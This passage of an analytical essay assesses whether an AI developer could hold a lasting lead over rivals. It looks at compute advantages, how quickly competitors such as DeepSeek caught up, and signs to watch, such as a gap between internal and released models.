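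Ideas can spread within months, but a rival that wants more chips has to buy them and build somewhere to run them. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took less than half as much computing power to train as GPT-4, so that data centre could in principle have trained it in about 17 hours.

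DeepSeek's model was nonetheless within a point of GPT-5 eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out. A large advantage in computing power has therefore produced only a fairly short lead so far, at least on public tests. The lead might last longer if the leaders stopped sharing results and kept their best models to themselves. In the earlier calculation, a follower with a tenth of the compute lags by 5 to 11 months if it gets every efficiency gain, but by about 18 months if it has to make every discovery alone.

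Automated research would make computing power even more valuable. Today a company with few chips can partly make up for the shortage by hiring excellent people, but if AI did all the research, the company would need chips to run its researchers too.

Revenue and investment can strengthen such an advantage. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest offering ever, ETV Bharat reports. A company that can raise so much money can buy chips that most followers can't afford. But several leading developers have access to large sums, so the concentration of computing power favours a lasting lead for a few companies more than for any one of them.

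### Signs that a lead might last

The record since 2024 is good evidence that developers have found it hard to stay far ahead. In that period, people did most of the research, companies usually sold their best models soon after building them, and rivals could quickly learn from those models. The argument for lasting dominance is about what happens once AI does the research, so the record is only a partial test of it.

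The most direct warning sign would be a widening gap between internal and released models. Every few months, outside evaluators could compare a company's best internal model with its best released one, and report the difference in scores and how long ago the better model finished training. Public rankings can't measure this gap. A growing gap would be especially worrying if the company had enough chips to serve customers and no safety reason to delay release.

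Cyber tests will offer a simpler check. If open models still trail closed ones by the four to seven months AISI reported, they should match the April 2026 results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026. A much longer delay would suggest that followers were finding the newest advances harder to copy. It would not necessarily mean that one leader was pulling away, because several closed developers might have made the same advances.

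If successive models from the same company stayed on top in both mathematics and software engineering for a year, that company's lead would be more convincing than any since GPT-4, especially if its margin over the second-placed company also grew in ECI points.

It would also help to know whether other laboratories are speeding up as much as Anthropic. If an outside group found a similar acceleration at OpenAI or Google, it would probably have causes that several developers can find or copy. If one company kept accelerating while its closest rivals, with similar numbers of chips, did not, the short leads of the past few years would be a poor guide to how long future leads will last.
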